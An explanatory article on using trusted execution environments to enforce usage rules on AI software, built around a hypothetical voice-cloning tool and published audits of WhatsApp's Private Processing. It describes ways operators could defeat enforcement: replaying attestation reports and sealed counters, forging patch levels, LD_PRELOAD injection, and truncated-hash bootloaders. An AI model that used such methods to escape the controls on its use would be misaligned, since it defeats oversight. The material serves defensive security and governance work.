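# Trusted execution environments for enforcing usage policies on AI software, and how they are attacked

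## What a trusted execution environment is and what it could enforce

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer where hardware protects running code from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Most mobile phones use one to guard the face or fingerprint data that unlocks the phone. Server processors from Intel and AMD also have TEEs, which cloud companies rent to customers who want to process sensitive records without letting the cloud company read those records. More recently, researchers have proposed using TEEs to run the code that limits what people may do with an AI system, on machines whose owners may want to remove those limits.

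Whoever controls a machine can override the rules in ordinary software running on it. A daily limit on an AI tool, for example, might be a few lines of code that look up a user's count, compare it with a limit of 20, and refuse the request if the count is too high. An administrator can delete those lines, raise the limit, or reset the count in the database. Scrambling the program helps little, because the processor needs readable instructions to run it, and the operating system can read and rewrite the memory that holds them.

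Putting the check deeper in the software doesn't help much either. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a module in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that isolates a process but can be switched off by another kernel module. On a rented cloud machine, the hypervisor runs below the kernel. It divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and can ordinarily read and write everything they hold. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, explains in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that a layer is only as secure as the layers beneath it. The consortium therefore excludes from its scope any TEE whose protection starts in software.

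An enclave is the protected program or virtual machine running inside a TEE. If it is a whole virtual machine, it is usually called a confidential virtual machine. The host is everything around the enclave, including the operating system, hypervisor, firmware and storage. The operator is the party that controls the host, which may be a cloud provider, an AI developer or a user with a laptop. The relying party is whoever needs convincing that the enclave runs the right code, such as a regulator or a company that has licensed its model to the operator.

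### How the hardware protects a program

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can inspect any program, and the hypervisor can inspect any operating system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes isolation as preventing even those lower levels from reading or tampering with the protected computation. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, the hypervisor still decides when a virtual machine runs, which physical memory it gets and how it reaches the network. But the processor checks memory accesses as they happen, and according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), swapping or remapping a page of the enclave's memory triggers a fault that the enclave can catch. A TEE also disables debugging tools such as breakpoints, which an administrator could otherwise use to stop a program halfway and change it.

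The memory chips sit outside the processor, so the TEE encrypts whatever the enclave stores there. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the running enclave, the enclave works on the readable data, and the processor encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. On AMD's chips, a small separate processor generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot reach. Encryption stops the hypervisor from reading a page but not from replacing it with an older encrypted copy, which will still decrypt correctly. AMD added hardware checks against this kind of replay with SEV-SNP in 2020, according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing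 Layer* (2025).

A measurement is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes the original method for Intel's SGX. While untrusted software builds the enclave, the processor logs each memory page's contents, position and security flags. The measurement is the SHA-256 hash of that log, and it becomes final before the enclave starts to run. Changing one constant in the code, such as a limit from 20 to 21, changes the measurement. ANSSI points out that on current designs an enclave can add memory pages after start-up that the measurement does not cover, so the initial code has to check whatever it loads later. A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, so a build with a back door still has a valid measurement.

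An enclave's memory is lost when it stops, so it must store any data it needs to keep on the host's disk. It first seals the data, which means encrypting them so that only the same enclave on the same machine can read them back. Intel (2016) explained that SGX derives the sealing key partly from secrets burned into the processor during manufacture, one of which Intel itself does not know, and partly from the enclave's identity. If the developer ties the key to the enclave's exact measurement, no other version of the program can read the data, including the next update. The developer can instead tie the key to their signature so that later versions can read the old data, which is the default in Intel's simplified development function. Neither choice shows that the data are recent. Anati and colleagues wrote that protection against replay requires an additional service from the platform, such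 as a monotonic counter, which can only go up.

Remote attestation lets a relying party check from a distance what an enclave is running. The hardware produces an attestation report (Intel calls it a quote), which is a signed statement containing the measurement. The attestation key that signs the report chains back to the chip maker or the cloud provider. The relying party verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. Without attestation, the relying party has only the operator's word that a TEE is being used at all.

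The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In ordinary cloud computing, it includes the processor, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the customer's own software. In theory, a TEE shrinks it to the processor, its firmware and the code inside the enclave. But ANSSI observes that cloud providers often insert their own start-up firmware into confidential virtual machines, and the customer may be unable to inspect it. Even without this firmware, the customer must still trust someone. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as trading "trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one", namely AMD, and add that the company housing the machine must also be trusted not to attack the chip with laboratory equipment.

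### The main families

TEEs differ mostly in how much software they protect and in who vouches for them with a signature. Intel's SGX protects one part of an application, so its TCB is small enough for a reviewer to read, but developers must split their program in two to use it. Confidential virtual machines run existing software unchanged, but their TCB includes an entire guest operating system. ANSSI expects most future development to go into confidential virtual machines.

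| Family | What it protects | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application (a process) | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | Reports come through Arm's Realm Management Monitor |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the normal system, on phones and embedded devices | The device vendor, by its own method if at all |
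| Apple Secure Enclave | A separate subsystem for sensitive user data in Apple devices | Apple |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A stripped-down virtual machine attached to a rented one | AWS |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | A GPU and its links to the processor and to other GPUs | NVIDIA, alongside the processor maker |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. TrustZone has no remote attestation of its own, as ANSSI notes in leaving it out of its analysis, so a remote relying party cannot verify what is running in it unless the phone's maker has added a way to do so. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a subsystem meant to keep user data safe even after an attacker has taken over the main kernel. Its aim is to protect the phone's user, not to give assurance to outsiders who distrust that user. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes virtual machines that have no persistent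 storage or external networking and are closed even to the administrator of the rented machine they belong to. But the Nitro Hypervisor, which is AWS software, produces the signed attestation document, so the document is useful to a relying party that distrusts an AWS customer but not to one that distrusts AWS itself. Arm's CCA was not yet available in the public cloud when *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) compared the families.

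For AI, the GPU row is the newest and probably the most important, since large models need hardware that processor-only TEEs do not cover. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the arrangement with Intel TDX. The GPU starts in a confidential state, encryption covers its links to the processor and to other GPUs, and the relying party checks an Intel quote together with a separate NVIDIA report. Allen and colleagues give a slowdown of under 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters and close to none for one with 70 billion. By their figures, purely cryptographic ways of doing similar work are far slower, taking about a minute to prove that a network of some 18 million parameters ran correctly, and roughly five minutes per word fragment to run a 7-billion-parameter model jointly between parties who hide their data from one another.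 Anyone who wants checkable rules on a large model at usable speed therefore has to consider TEEs, despite their faults.

### From keeping secrets to enforcing rules

People usually use this hardware to keep data secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to a typical AI service: a model owner who wants to hide the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a user who wants to hide prompts and answers, and a service provider who wants to assure them both that it cannot see what they hide. The provider has agreed to this arrangement and gains customers from it.

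When a TEE is used to enforce a usage policy, by contrast, the relying party wants the operator to obey a rule, and the operator may lose money or convenience by obeying. The most important property is what the Confidential Computing Consortium calls code integrity, meaning that no unauthorised party can add, remove or alter code in the TEE. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this property against developers who advertise a safety filter and then skip it. The enclave attests that a named open-source filter ran before each response. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) puts a monitor inside the TEE that checks each action of an AI agent against a list of permitted tools, permitted system calls and applicable regulations. The monitor blocks any action that does not comply and keeps a record that several regulators can verify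 independently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would stop any operation that takes a training run past a set amount of computation.

A TEE cannot force an operator to run the enclave. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, and the hypervisor can pause or terminate a virtual machine at any time. A rule in an enclave therefore constrains the operator only if the operator needs something that only the enclave can supply. That might be the model itself, if the weights are encrypted and their owner releases the key only to an enclave with the right measurement. It might be the attestation report, if customers or regulators reject anyone who cannot show one. If the operator has an unencrypted copy of the weights and nobody asks for reports, the enclave does not constrain the operator. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a means of enforcement,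 because it prevents the operator from running the same model elsewhere without the rules.

The change of purpose also makes known weaknesses more serious. ANSSI judges that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and it advises customers worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware. Someone protecting medical records can follow that advice, but someone trying to enforce a policy on an unwilling operator often can't, because the policy has to hold on the operator's machine.

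### A voice-cloning tool with three rules

A hypothetical voice-cloning tool takes a sample of someone speaking and a script, and produces an audio clip of that voice reading the script. Its developer licenses it to companies that run it on their own or rented machines, and sets three rules. Each account may make at most 20 clips a day. The tool must refuse scripts for fraud, such as a call from a supposed grandson who needs bail money. It may clone a voice only with the speaker's recorded consent.

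All three would fit in one enclave, and all three need the developer's code to run unmodified. That is nearly enough for the fraud filter, because it returns a yes or a no for each script without relying on earlier requests. If the enclave also generates the audio from the script it has just checked, the operator cannot swap in a different script. The TEE does not affect how well the filter recognises fraud.

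To enforce the rate limit, the enclave also has to store a count of each account's clips. Suppose an account has made 20 clips by noon and the enclave has sealed that count to the host's disk. The operator cannot read the sealed file or forge a new one, but can keep a copy from when the count was 3, stop the enclave, put the old file back and restart the enclave. The old file decrypts correctly because it is genuine, and the account can make 17 more clips. Sealing does not ensure freshness, which means that the data is the latest version. The enclave also needs a way to determine when each day ends, and it cannot simply rely on the host's clock.

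Consent is even harder to check because it depends on a fact outside the machine. The enclave can confirm that a particular service signed a consent recording and that the recording has not changed since, but these checks do not establish that the speaker was who they claimed to be. Allen and colleagues make the same point about weather data: a trusted computer can guarantee that a report of rain in New York came from a given website, but not that it is raining there. The problem is especially awkward for voice-cloning tools, because they can be used to forge a recording of someone giving consent.

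## Deciding who is distrusted and where the enforcing code should run

Before choosing hardware, the developer of the voice-cloning tool has to decide whom it expects to break the rules. If it worries only about its users, it can run the tool on its own servers and may not need an enclave. If it licenses the tool to other companies, it has to worry about them too. The code that enforces the rules can run in three places, each with a different operator with different reasons to cheat.

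| Where the rules run | Operator | Relying party | What the operator gains by cheating | Can the operator touch the hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI provider's servers | The provider | Users, business customers or a regulator | Lower costs, more sales, data it promised not to keep | Yes in its own data centre, no on rented machines |
| A third party's servers | A licensee or hosting company | The model's developer | Sales that the licence forbids, unpaid use, or the model itself | Yes on its own premises, no on rented machines |
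| The user's device | The user | The provider | Free, unlimited and unfiltered use | Yes, in private and for as long as they like |

### Three places to run the rules

Outsiders can't see what happens on an AI provider's servers, so the provider could skip a content filter to save money or answer with a cheaper model than the customer asked for. *Is private inference real yet?* (2026), a public registry that tests TEE-based AI services every day, records a case from May 2026 in which a client program asked for the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and got answers from a Qwen model instead, even though the service used TEEs. The client caught the switch by comparing the two models' names. An enclave can let outsiders check more than the name. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that hashes the model's weights once at start-up, then hashes and signs the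 inputs and outputs of each computation. A regulator can recompute the hashes to confirm that a particular model, under a particular policy, produced the output.

Developers also have reasons to put a model on machines they don't run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention cloud providers, smaller data centres close to users (for faster responses) and customers' own premises. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* recommends that the developer verify the TEE before releasing the key to the model, and that the end user verify it too. Google sells a service for this situation, Confidential Space. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes removing the workload's operator from the trust boundary as a key design principle. A developer who distrusts a licensee can also require it to rent machines from a large cloud company. The licensee then cannot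 open the machines, and the cloud company has little reason to attack its own hardware on the licensee's behalf.

A user who wants to break the rules on their own laptop can physically attack it at any time. Several designs nevertheless try to bind a model to a device. In *Tessera* (2026), the manufacturer fuses a private key into each chip, and the developer encrypts the model's key so that only that chip can recover it. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licensing weights in a similar way, so that a customer cannot copy them to a second device. A device's TEE is usually too slow to run a neural network alone, so in *Amulet* (2025) the TEE decrypts the weights, disguises them mathematically and sends the disguised version to the ordinary graphics chip, which does most of the computation.

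### What the enclave has to withhold

A TEE cannot make the operator use the enclave, so an operator could leave it running and serve customers from an ordinary program on another machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which looks at ways of building usage limits into AI chips, likewise concludes that software backed by a TEE can help verify how someone used the hardware but cannot stop them from using it in ways that break the guarantee.

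The enclave therefore has to hold something the operator can't get elsewhere and can't use without passing the check.

The model is usually the most useful thing to withhold, and the developer can encrypt it and store it anywhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the enclave then gets the decryption key. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to a key server in a signed attestation report. The server checks the report, encrypts the model's decryption key with that public key and sends it back. The operator's machine carries these messages but can't read the model's key. The key has to be sent after the check, rather than stored in the enclave's program file, because anyone can take that file apart and find a secret in it.

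It matters who controls the key server. Cloud companies offer ready-made key servers with rules such as "release this key only to an enclave with this measurement". Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit that rule and decrypt the weights. If the key server runs in the licensee's own cloud account, the licensee is already the administrator and could do the same without breaking in. The developer could run its own key server, but would then have to protect the keys and check attestation reports correctly itself. Either way, the key server should log every key release.

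The enclave could instead hold a service credential, which is a password or signing key that another service requires. An advantage of a credential over weights is that the other service can stop accepting it. Once the weights leak, the operator can run the model without the rules, and no later update to the enclave can prevent that.

Developers can easily misapply the requirement that every use pass through the check. Suppose an enclave reads each script and returns "allowed" or "refused" to an ordinary program that holds the voice model. The attestation report would be genuine and the filter would run every time, but the operator could edit the ordinary program to treat "refused" as "allowed". The enclave therefore has to perform the valuable step itself, which in this case is generating the speech.

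### The voice-cloning tool in each place

A developer that runs the tool on its own servers already has the weights in readable form, so an enclave cannot withhold them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention ways to lock developers out of their own weights, such as training inside a TEE or destroying every unencrypted copy after training, but these are meant for models dangerous enough to need protection from governments. For a voice tool, pressure would have to come from outside the company. A regulator could make attestation a condition of doing business, or an audiobook platform could refuse any clip without an attestation report. Each report would show that one clip followed the rules, but not whether the developer had made other clips on a different server.

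An enclave is most useful when a licensee runs the tool. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to an enclave that contains the clip counter, the fraud filter, the consent check and the voice model. The voice sample and the script go in, and only finished audio comes out. The part of the model that turns a recording into a numerical description of a voice should also run inside the enclave, because a licensee who obtained that description might be able to feed it to other software. A licensee who turns the enclave off can't run the model, and so has no service to sell. Withholding the weights also stops the licensee from retraining the model to ignore its limits.

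The licensee could still get around this arrangement. It keeps the administrative tools for shutting down, duplicating or reconfiguring services, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the control plane, so it could start several copies of the enclave, each with its own count of clips. However secure the enclave is, the licensee could also escape the developer's rules by switching to a different voice model, and it would lose little by doing so if a free one is nearly as good.

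If the tool runs on the user's laptop, the design depends on whether it must work offline. If every clip needs a response from the developer's server, that server can count clips with ordinary code, and the user can't edit the count. An enclave on the laptop might still be useful, for instance to filter scripts the user doesn't want to upload. If the tool must work offline, enforcing all three rules depends on hardware the user has physical access to.

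### How ready governance researchers think TEEs are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". TEEs that can prove facts about AI workloads to a regulator get the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D". Ansari cites the long history of attacks on Intel's SGX and the fact that GPU TEEs could not yet protect work spread over many chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. The second obstacle has shrunk because NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between them. Ansari gives a better rating, "near-term", to remote attestation that builds on existing commercial TEEs and does not have to resist a government with physical access. Ansari also rates hardware off-switches as needing R&D, and physical inspections and cloud companies' power to suspend customers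 as deployable now.

Ansari's second taxonomy, *Beyond Training* (2026), covers rules that apply when people use a model, which is closer to the voice-cloning case. It rates TEE attestation "near-term", or roughly two to three years away. The rating is higher partly because answering a request is a much smaller job than training a frontier model. Ansari attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology.

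In a survey of vendor documentation from May 2026, Ansari found that Google Cloud and Amazon both rent out TEEs, but neither offered TEE-protected inference through its main AI service, Vertex AI or Bedrock. Ansari also found no documentation of confidential inference from OpenAI or Anthropic, although Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes it as something the company is researching and building.

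Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company outside that survey, has gone further. In September 2026 it began offering TEE-protected use of its own models at no extra charge. The service runs on Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere says every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner notes that it is not entirely clear whether verification happens on each request or only when the machine starts. Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

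Publishing code helps because a measurement means little to someone who can't inspect the program behind it. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticizes Google's Private AI Compute on these grounds, calling its protections difficult to verify. Even services that can be inspected may have obvious security flaws. In May 2026 the registry of TEE-based services found that one provider, RedPill, was running some models on a development version of its operating system that let the operator log in remotely. Anyone who verified the measurement without knowing this would have approved an enclave the operator could enter.

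*Beyond Training* also rates each mechanism against different adversaries. The one that matters most here is the deployer, meaning whoever serves the model to users, at three levels of resources:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a deployer with moderate resources | Against a government as deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | Near-term | Adequate | Partial |
| Content filters | Deployable | Inadequate | Inadequate |
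| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires R&D | Not adequate | Inadequate |

A moderately capable deployer can defeat filters by hosting the model itself and turning them off. TEE attestation is harder to defeat because the deployer cannot easily forge the signature, though a government might compromise the vendor's keys. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a government that deploys the model, and only three offer even partial protection: TEE attestation, signed records of an AI agent's tool calls, and rate limits. The argument for rate limits is that even a government must cross a platform's boundary to reach commercial scale, which seems doubtful for an operator that owns enough servers.

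These ratings are useful as a rough guide. Ansari scored TEEs as if vendors had already built them into their AI services, which makes the scores too favorable. The grid also lists TEEs as adequate against a moderately capable deployer but not against a weak one, which is hard to explain. A second researcher re-rated the readiness of only seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a more ambitious case for hardware. Open-weight models are ones whose weights anyone can download, and Gomes argues that restricting them pushes people towards unmonitored tools and deepens poorer countries' dependence on foreign companies. Gomes also points to research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to strip a model's safety training. The proposed alternative is to let the weights circulate and put rules into the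 chips that run them, starting with three:

- Training runs above a set size must produce a signed record of the computation and hardware used.
- The most capable models must run only as specific, attested copies.
- Chips must check in periodically with an oversight body and lose some capability if they miss the deadline.

For machines that are rarely online, Gomes suggests licences that the chip checks locally and someone renews from time to time.

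Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run them on an ordinary chip outside an enclave, so an enclave can't enforce a policy by withholding them. Tying a model to attested copies would therefore mean distributing it in encrypted form, which is much less open than the present arrangement. Otherwise the chip itself has to withhold computing power, which requires new hardware. Gomes accepts that older chips would escape the rules for years and compares this to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. The comparison fits frontier models, which need the newest chips, better than it fits voice cloning, where a small model can run for years on a computer that someone already owns. The rules on training runs and attested copies would not cover such a small model anyway.

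### Alternatives to a TEE

The simplest alternative is ordinary code on the provider's server. All four vendors in *Beyond Training* already offer content filters and rate limits this way. Anthropic's published rate limits ran from 50 requests a minute for new customers to 4,000 for the highest standard tier. Ordinary code is cheap and easy to change, and users can't access it. If the voice-cloning developer hosts the tool itself and nobody demands proof of enforcement, this is the sensible choice.

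Its weakness is that outsiders have to take the provider's word. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported that some AI providers had failed to protect their customers' prompts. Dragos had planted secrets in prompts, which exposed months of theft (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026). OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many AI providers, then dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for "Zero Data Retention", some of them only as a precaution (OpenRouter, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). A well-designed enclave would have made such theft harder, because an intruder who controls the host still can't read the enclave's memory.

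Dragos was in effect carrying out an outside audit. An auditor can check things that attestation can't, such as whether the fraud filter recognises fraud, or whether the provider has a second set of servers with no filter. But an auditor sees only a sample, and the operator can change the software the next day. In the hardware taxonomy, Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

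Auditors can use TEEs to keep their results checkable after the audit. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an enclave loads the test code, the test data and the model's weights, runs the tests and publishes a result tied to the hashes of all three. If the provider later attests the hash of the model it is serving, customers can check whether it is the model that passed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a design that lets customers who can't see a proprietary model check that the provider trained it on the agreed data and is using it to produce the answers. The design requires only that each individual array of weights fit in the TEE's memory, which may be too small for the whole model.

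Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusted hardware, so they would remove the need to trust a chip maker and the risk of attacks on the memory bus. The operator produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular output, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Jin and colleagues, whose system uses a TEE to prove that a content filter ran, call the proofs "prohibitive". Ansari expects the necessary research to take roughly five to ten years, and no surveyed vendor offers such proofs.

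Even proofs that took little computation would not help a developer who distrusts its licensee. Whoever produces the proof needs the weights in readable form, so the licensee would have a copy it could run without any rules or proofs. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, could in principle keep the weights hidden, but *OpenPcc* gives a speed of about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second for one such system.

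## Checking a remote attestation, step by step

Before the developer's key server sends a licensee the key to the voice model, it has to check that the machine requesting the key is running the approved enclave. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, defines three roles for this process in RFC 9334. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. In the voice-cloning case, the licensee's enclave is the attester, and the key server can be both verifier and relying party. If the developer uses a cloud company as the verifier, it also has to trust that company's result.

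A full check goes like this:

1. The relying party sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The enclave obtains a signed attestation report containing the nonce and sends it back.
3. The relying party checks that the signature chains back to the chip maker.
4. It checks that the processor's firmware has the required security patches.
5. It compares the measurement with one computed from published source code.
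6. It checks a hash that ties the report to a particular input, output or connection.
7. Only then does it release the secret or accept the result.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists only three checks for the relying party: a valid signature, the expected measurement and a fresh nonce. A system that makes only these checks can still accept a report from unpatched firmware, or one that belongs to someone else's connection.

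The best-documented failures come from WhatsApp's Private Processing. In this service, Meta's servers summarise users' encrypted messages inside AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. The user's phone is the relying party, and it has to guard against Meta, the operator. Before launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses, including ones that Meta's own engineers could exploit with physical access to the servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes 28 issues, 8 of them of high severity. Meta resolved 16, partly resolved 4 and left 8 open, all of low severity or informational, such as the risk that the length of an encrypted answer reveals something about its content. A second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the same service and made 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16 (Bakos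 Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*).

### Asking for a fresh report

If a report doesn't include a nonce, an attacker can record a genuine one and present it again later. Private Processing originally had this weakness. Its reports contained a hash of the public key that the enclave used for encrypted connections, so a phone could tell that the key had once belonged to a genuine enclave, but not whether it still did.

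Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers could have exploited this. The engineers would buy an ordinary AMD processor, start the genuine WhatsApp image on it and tamper with its memory until they could extract the enclave's private key. They would then take the key and the matching report into Meta's network and install a program between users and the real service. Phones would accept the old report, and the program would read every message before passing it on. The hardware attack has to work only once, in a laboratory where nobody notices failed attempts. This also makes slow attacks practical, such as side-channel attacks that need millions of signatures to reveal a key.

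Meta fixed this by adding to the report the random number, or nonce, that a phone sends at the start of each encrypted connection. The phone now rejects any report with a different number. Trail of Bits marked the issue as resolved, but later research, described below, found that a fresh nonce does not stop every attack of this type.

### Checking who signed it

Each AMD processor signs reports with a key that it derives from a secret in the chip and from its firmware version. AMD issues a certificate for that key, and the certificate chains through an intermediate key to a root key. The WhatsApp app contains the root key, so it can check the whole chain without asking Meta.

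A valid certificate chain shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine AMD chip, but not who owns the chip or what they have done to it. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp would accept a report from any AMD chip, although keys extracted from compromised chips were freely available online and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. They recommended a list of permitted chips. They also said the client should read the chip's identity from AMD's certificate, because checking the matching field in the report is not enough.

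Meta now records each machine's identity when the machine joins the service, and publishes a digest of each chip's certificate in a public log run by the internet company Cloudflare. The two auditors disagreed about how well this type of measure works. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the logs include device identities. Hess and colleagues considered the issue only partly resolved, because recording a chip when it first appears doesn't show whether someone had already tampered with it.

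For enforcing a policy, the stricter view seems right, and the developer's key server should refuse any chip that isn't on its list. A log helps an auditor discover a suspicious chip only afterwards, when the chip may already have the voice model's key. Even with the list, a licensee with physical access could attack a listed chip and use that chip's key to forge reports.

A GPU has its own report and its own chain, which leads to NVIDIA. The enclave has to check this report before sending the GPU anything secret. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp enclaves weren't doing so, another high-severity issue, and Meta added the check. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, since updated), the enclave compares the GPU's report with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down if they don't match. If the voice-cloning enclave skipped this step, it could send the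 decrypted model to a GPU whose memory the licensee can read.

### Checking the patch level

AMD regularly fixes security holes in the firmware that produces attestation reports, so a relying party needs to know which patches a machine has. The firmware writes a patch level into the report, and AMD writes one into the certificate for the signing key.

Only the patch level in the certificate is safe to rely on. Firmware can derive the signing keys for its own patch level and lower ones, but not for higher ones. Compromised firmware can write any patch level into a report, but it can't sign the report with a key for a level higher than its own.

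The WhatsApp client checked only the patch level in the report. According to Hess and colleagues, an attacker could have taken a processor with old firmware, used a bug known since 2021 to load malicious firmware, and produced a validly signed report with the genuine WhatsApp measurement and the latest patch numbers. The certificate would have shown the old patch level, but the client didn't compare it with the report. It now compares them for four components and enforces minimum levels written into the app.

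The voice-cloning developer would have to raise its own minimum accepted version after each AMD security bulletin. Raising it right away would cut off licensees who haven't installed the update, but waiting would let a dishonest licensee exploit a published vulnerability.

The report also lists some of the settings the virtual machine started with. The client must at least reject machines that allow debugging. Hess and colleagues recommended enforcing eight settings, including one that hides encrypted memory from the host and one that forbids add-on memory devices, which an attacker could use to replay old memory contents. Meta enforced the settings on debugging and on moving a running machine to another host, and used other means to stop threads from sharing processor cores. It said its version of the Linux kernel didn't support the rest, so the issue remained only partly resolved. A protection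 in the chip maker's manual may therefore be unavailable in practice if the kernel doesn't support it.

### Comparing the measurement with published source

A measurement is useful only if the relying party knows what value to expect. The voice-cloning developer can compute the value from its own build. A regulator or an audiobook platform would have to trust the value the developer gives them, or compile the published source code and measure the result.

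Compiling the source yourself works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often aren't, because compilers insert dates and folder names, or the build downloads whatever version of a library is newest. Even a harmless difference of one byte changes the measurement.

Meta's images were not reproducible. Someone had compiled the bootloader by hand, and the build system fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues describe how one engineer with access to that storage could exploit this. The bootloader is supposed to compare the full 32-byte hash of each file it starts with the expected hash. The engineer replaces the bootloader with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes. Every normal test still passes, and the altered image gets an approved measurement along with other, legitimate changes. The engineer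 then generates malicious start-up files until the first 4 bytes of one file's hash match the expected ones. This takes about 4 billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can easily do. An enclave started with that file still has the approved measurement, but the engineer has full control of it.

Meta now builds its binaries from version-controlled source or checks them against recorded hashes, and it has moved part of the system to open-source software. These changes make it harder for one employee to act alone. But when Trail of Bits finished its review, outsiders still could not rebuild the complete images, so the issue was only partly resolved.

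Meta relies on a public log to fill the gap. It submits each approved measurement to Cloudflare, which signs it and adds it to the log. Phones will not connect to an enclave whose measurement lacks this signature, and researchers can inspect the published images. Hess and colleagues call the standard "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may get in, provided someone is likely to find it eventually. The risk of discovery deters a large company with a reputation to lose, but the standard offers less to a developer whose model could leak on the first day.

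Bakos Lang and colleagues also found that the log's signatures never expired. An attacker could have kept running an old image with known vulnerabilities indefinitely, and phones would have accepted it because Cloudflare had once signed it. Signatures for virtual machine images now expire after three weeks. The auditors still concluded that users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the closed-source parts and not to collude with Cloudflare. They recommended open source code and reproducible builds for everything.

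### Finding what the measurement leaves out

Even a reproducible image can misbehave if it loads something from the host after the processor has measured the image. Two of the high-severity issues were of this type.

The first involved a disk of configuration files that the host gave each virtual machine and that the measurement did not cover. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, a variable called LD_PRELOAD tells a program to load extra code before its own. An engineer could put malicious code on the disk, named to look like one of Cloudflare's signed proofs, and set LD_PRELOAD to point to it. The enclave would run the code with full privileges and still produce a valid report with the approved measurement. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables, with values of at most 50 characters and no slashes, so a value can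 no longer point to a file elsewhere on the disk.

The other involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs while starting up, and in a virtual machine the hypervisor supplies the tables. Hess and colleagues wrote a table describing a device that didn't exist. When the virtual machine started, it ran the fake device's set-up program, which wrote a number of their choosing into memory that the hypervisor should not have been able to change. An attacker could have run malicious code the same way. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and that hash is now part of the measurement.

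In another example, NCC Group found that the virtual machine set up any network connection the hypervisor offered, including ones it didn't need, and private data could have leaked through them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* gives the general rule that an enclave must treat any data it loads as potentially hostile unless the measurement covers it.

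The rule matters for the voice-cloning tool. If the enclave reads its daily limit from a settings file on the licensee's disk, the licensee can change 20 to 2,000 without changing the measurement. The developer can avoid this by putting the limit in the measured code, or by having the enclave check the file against a hash in that code.

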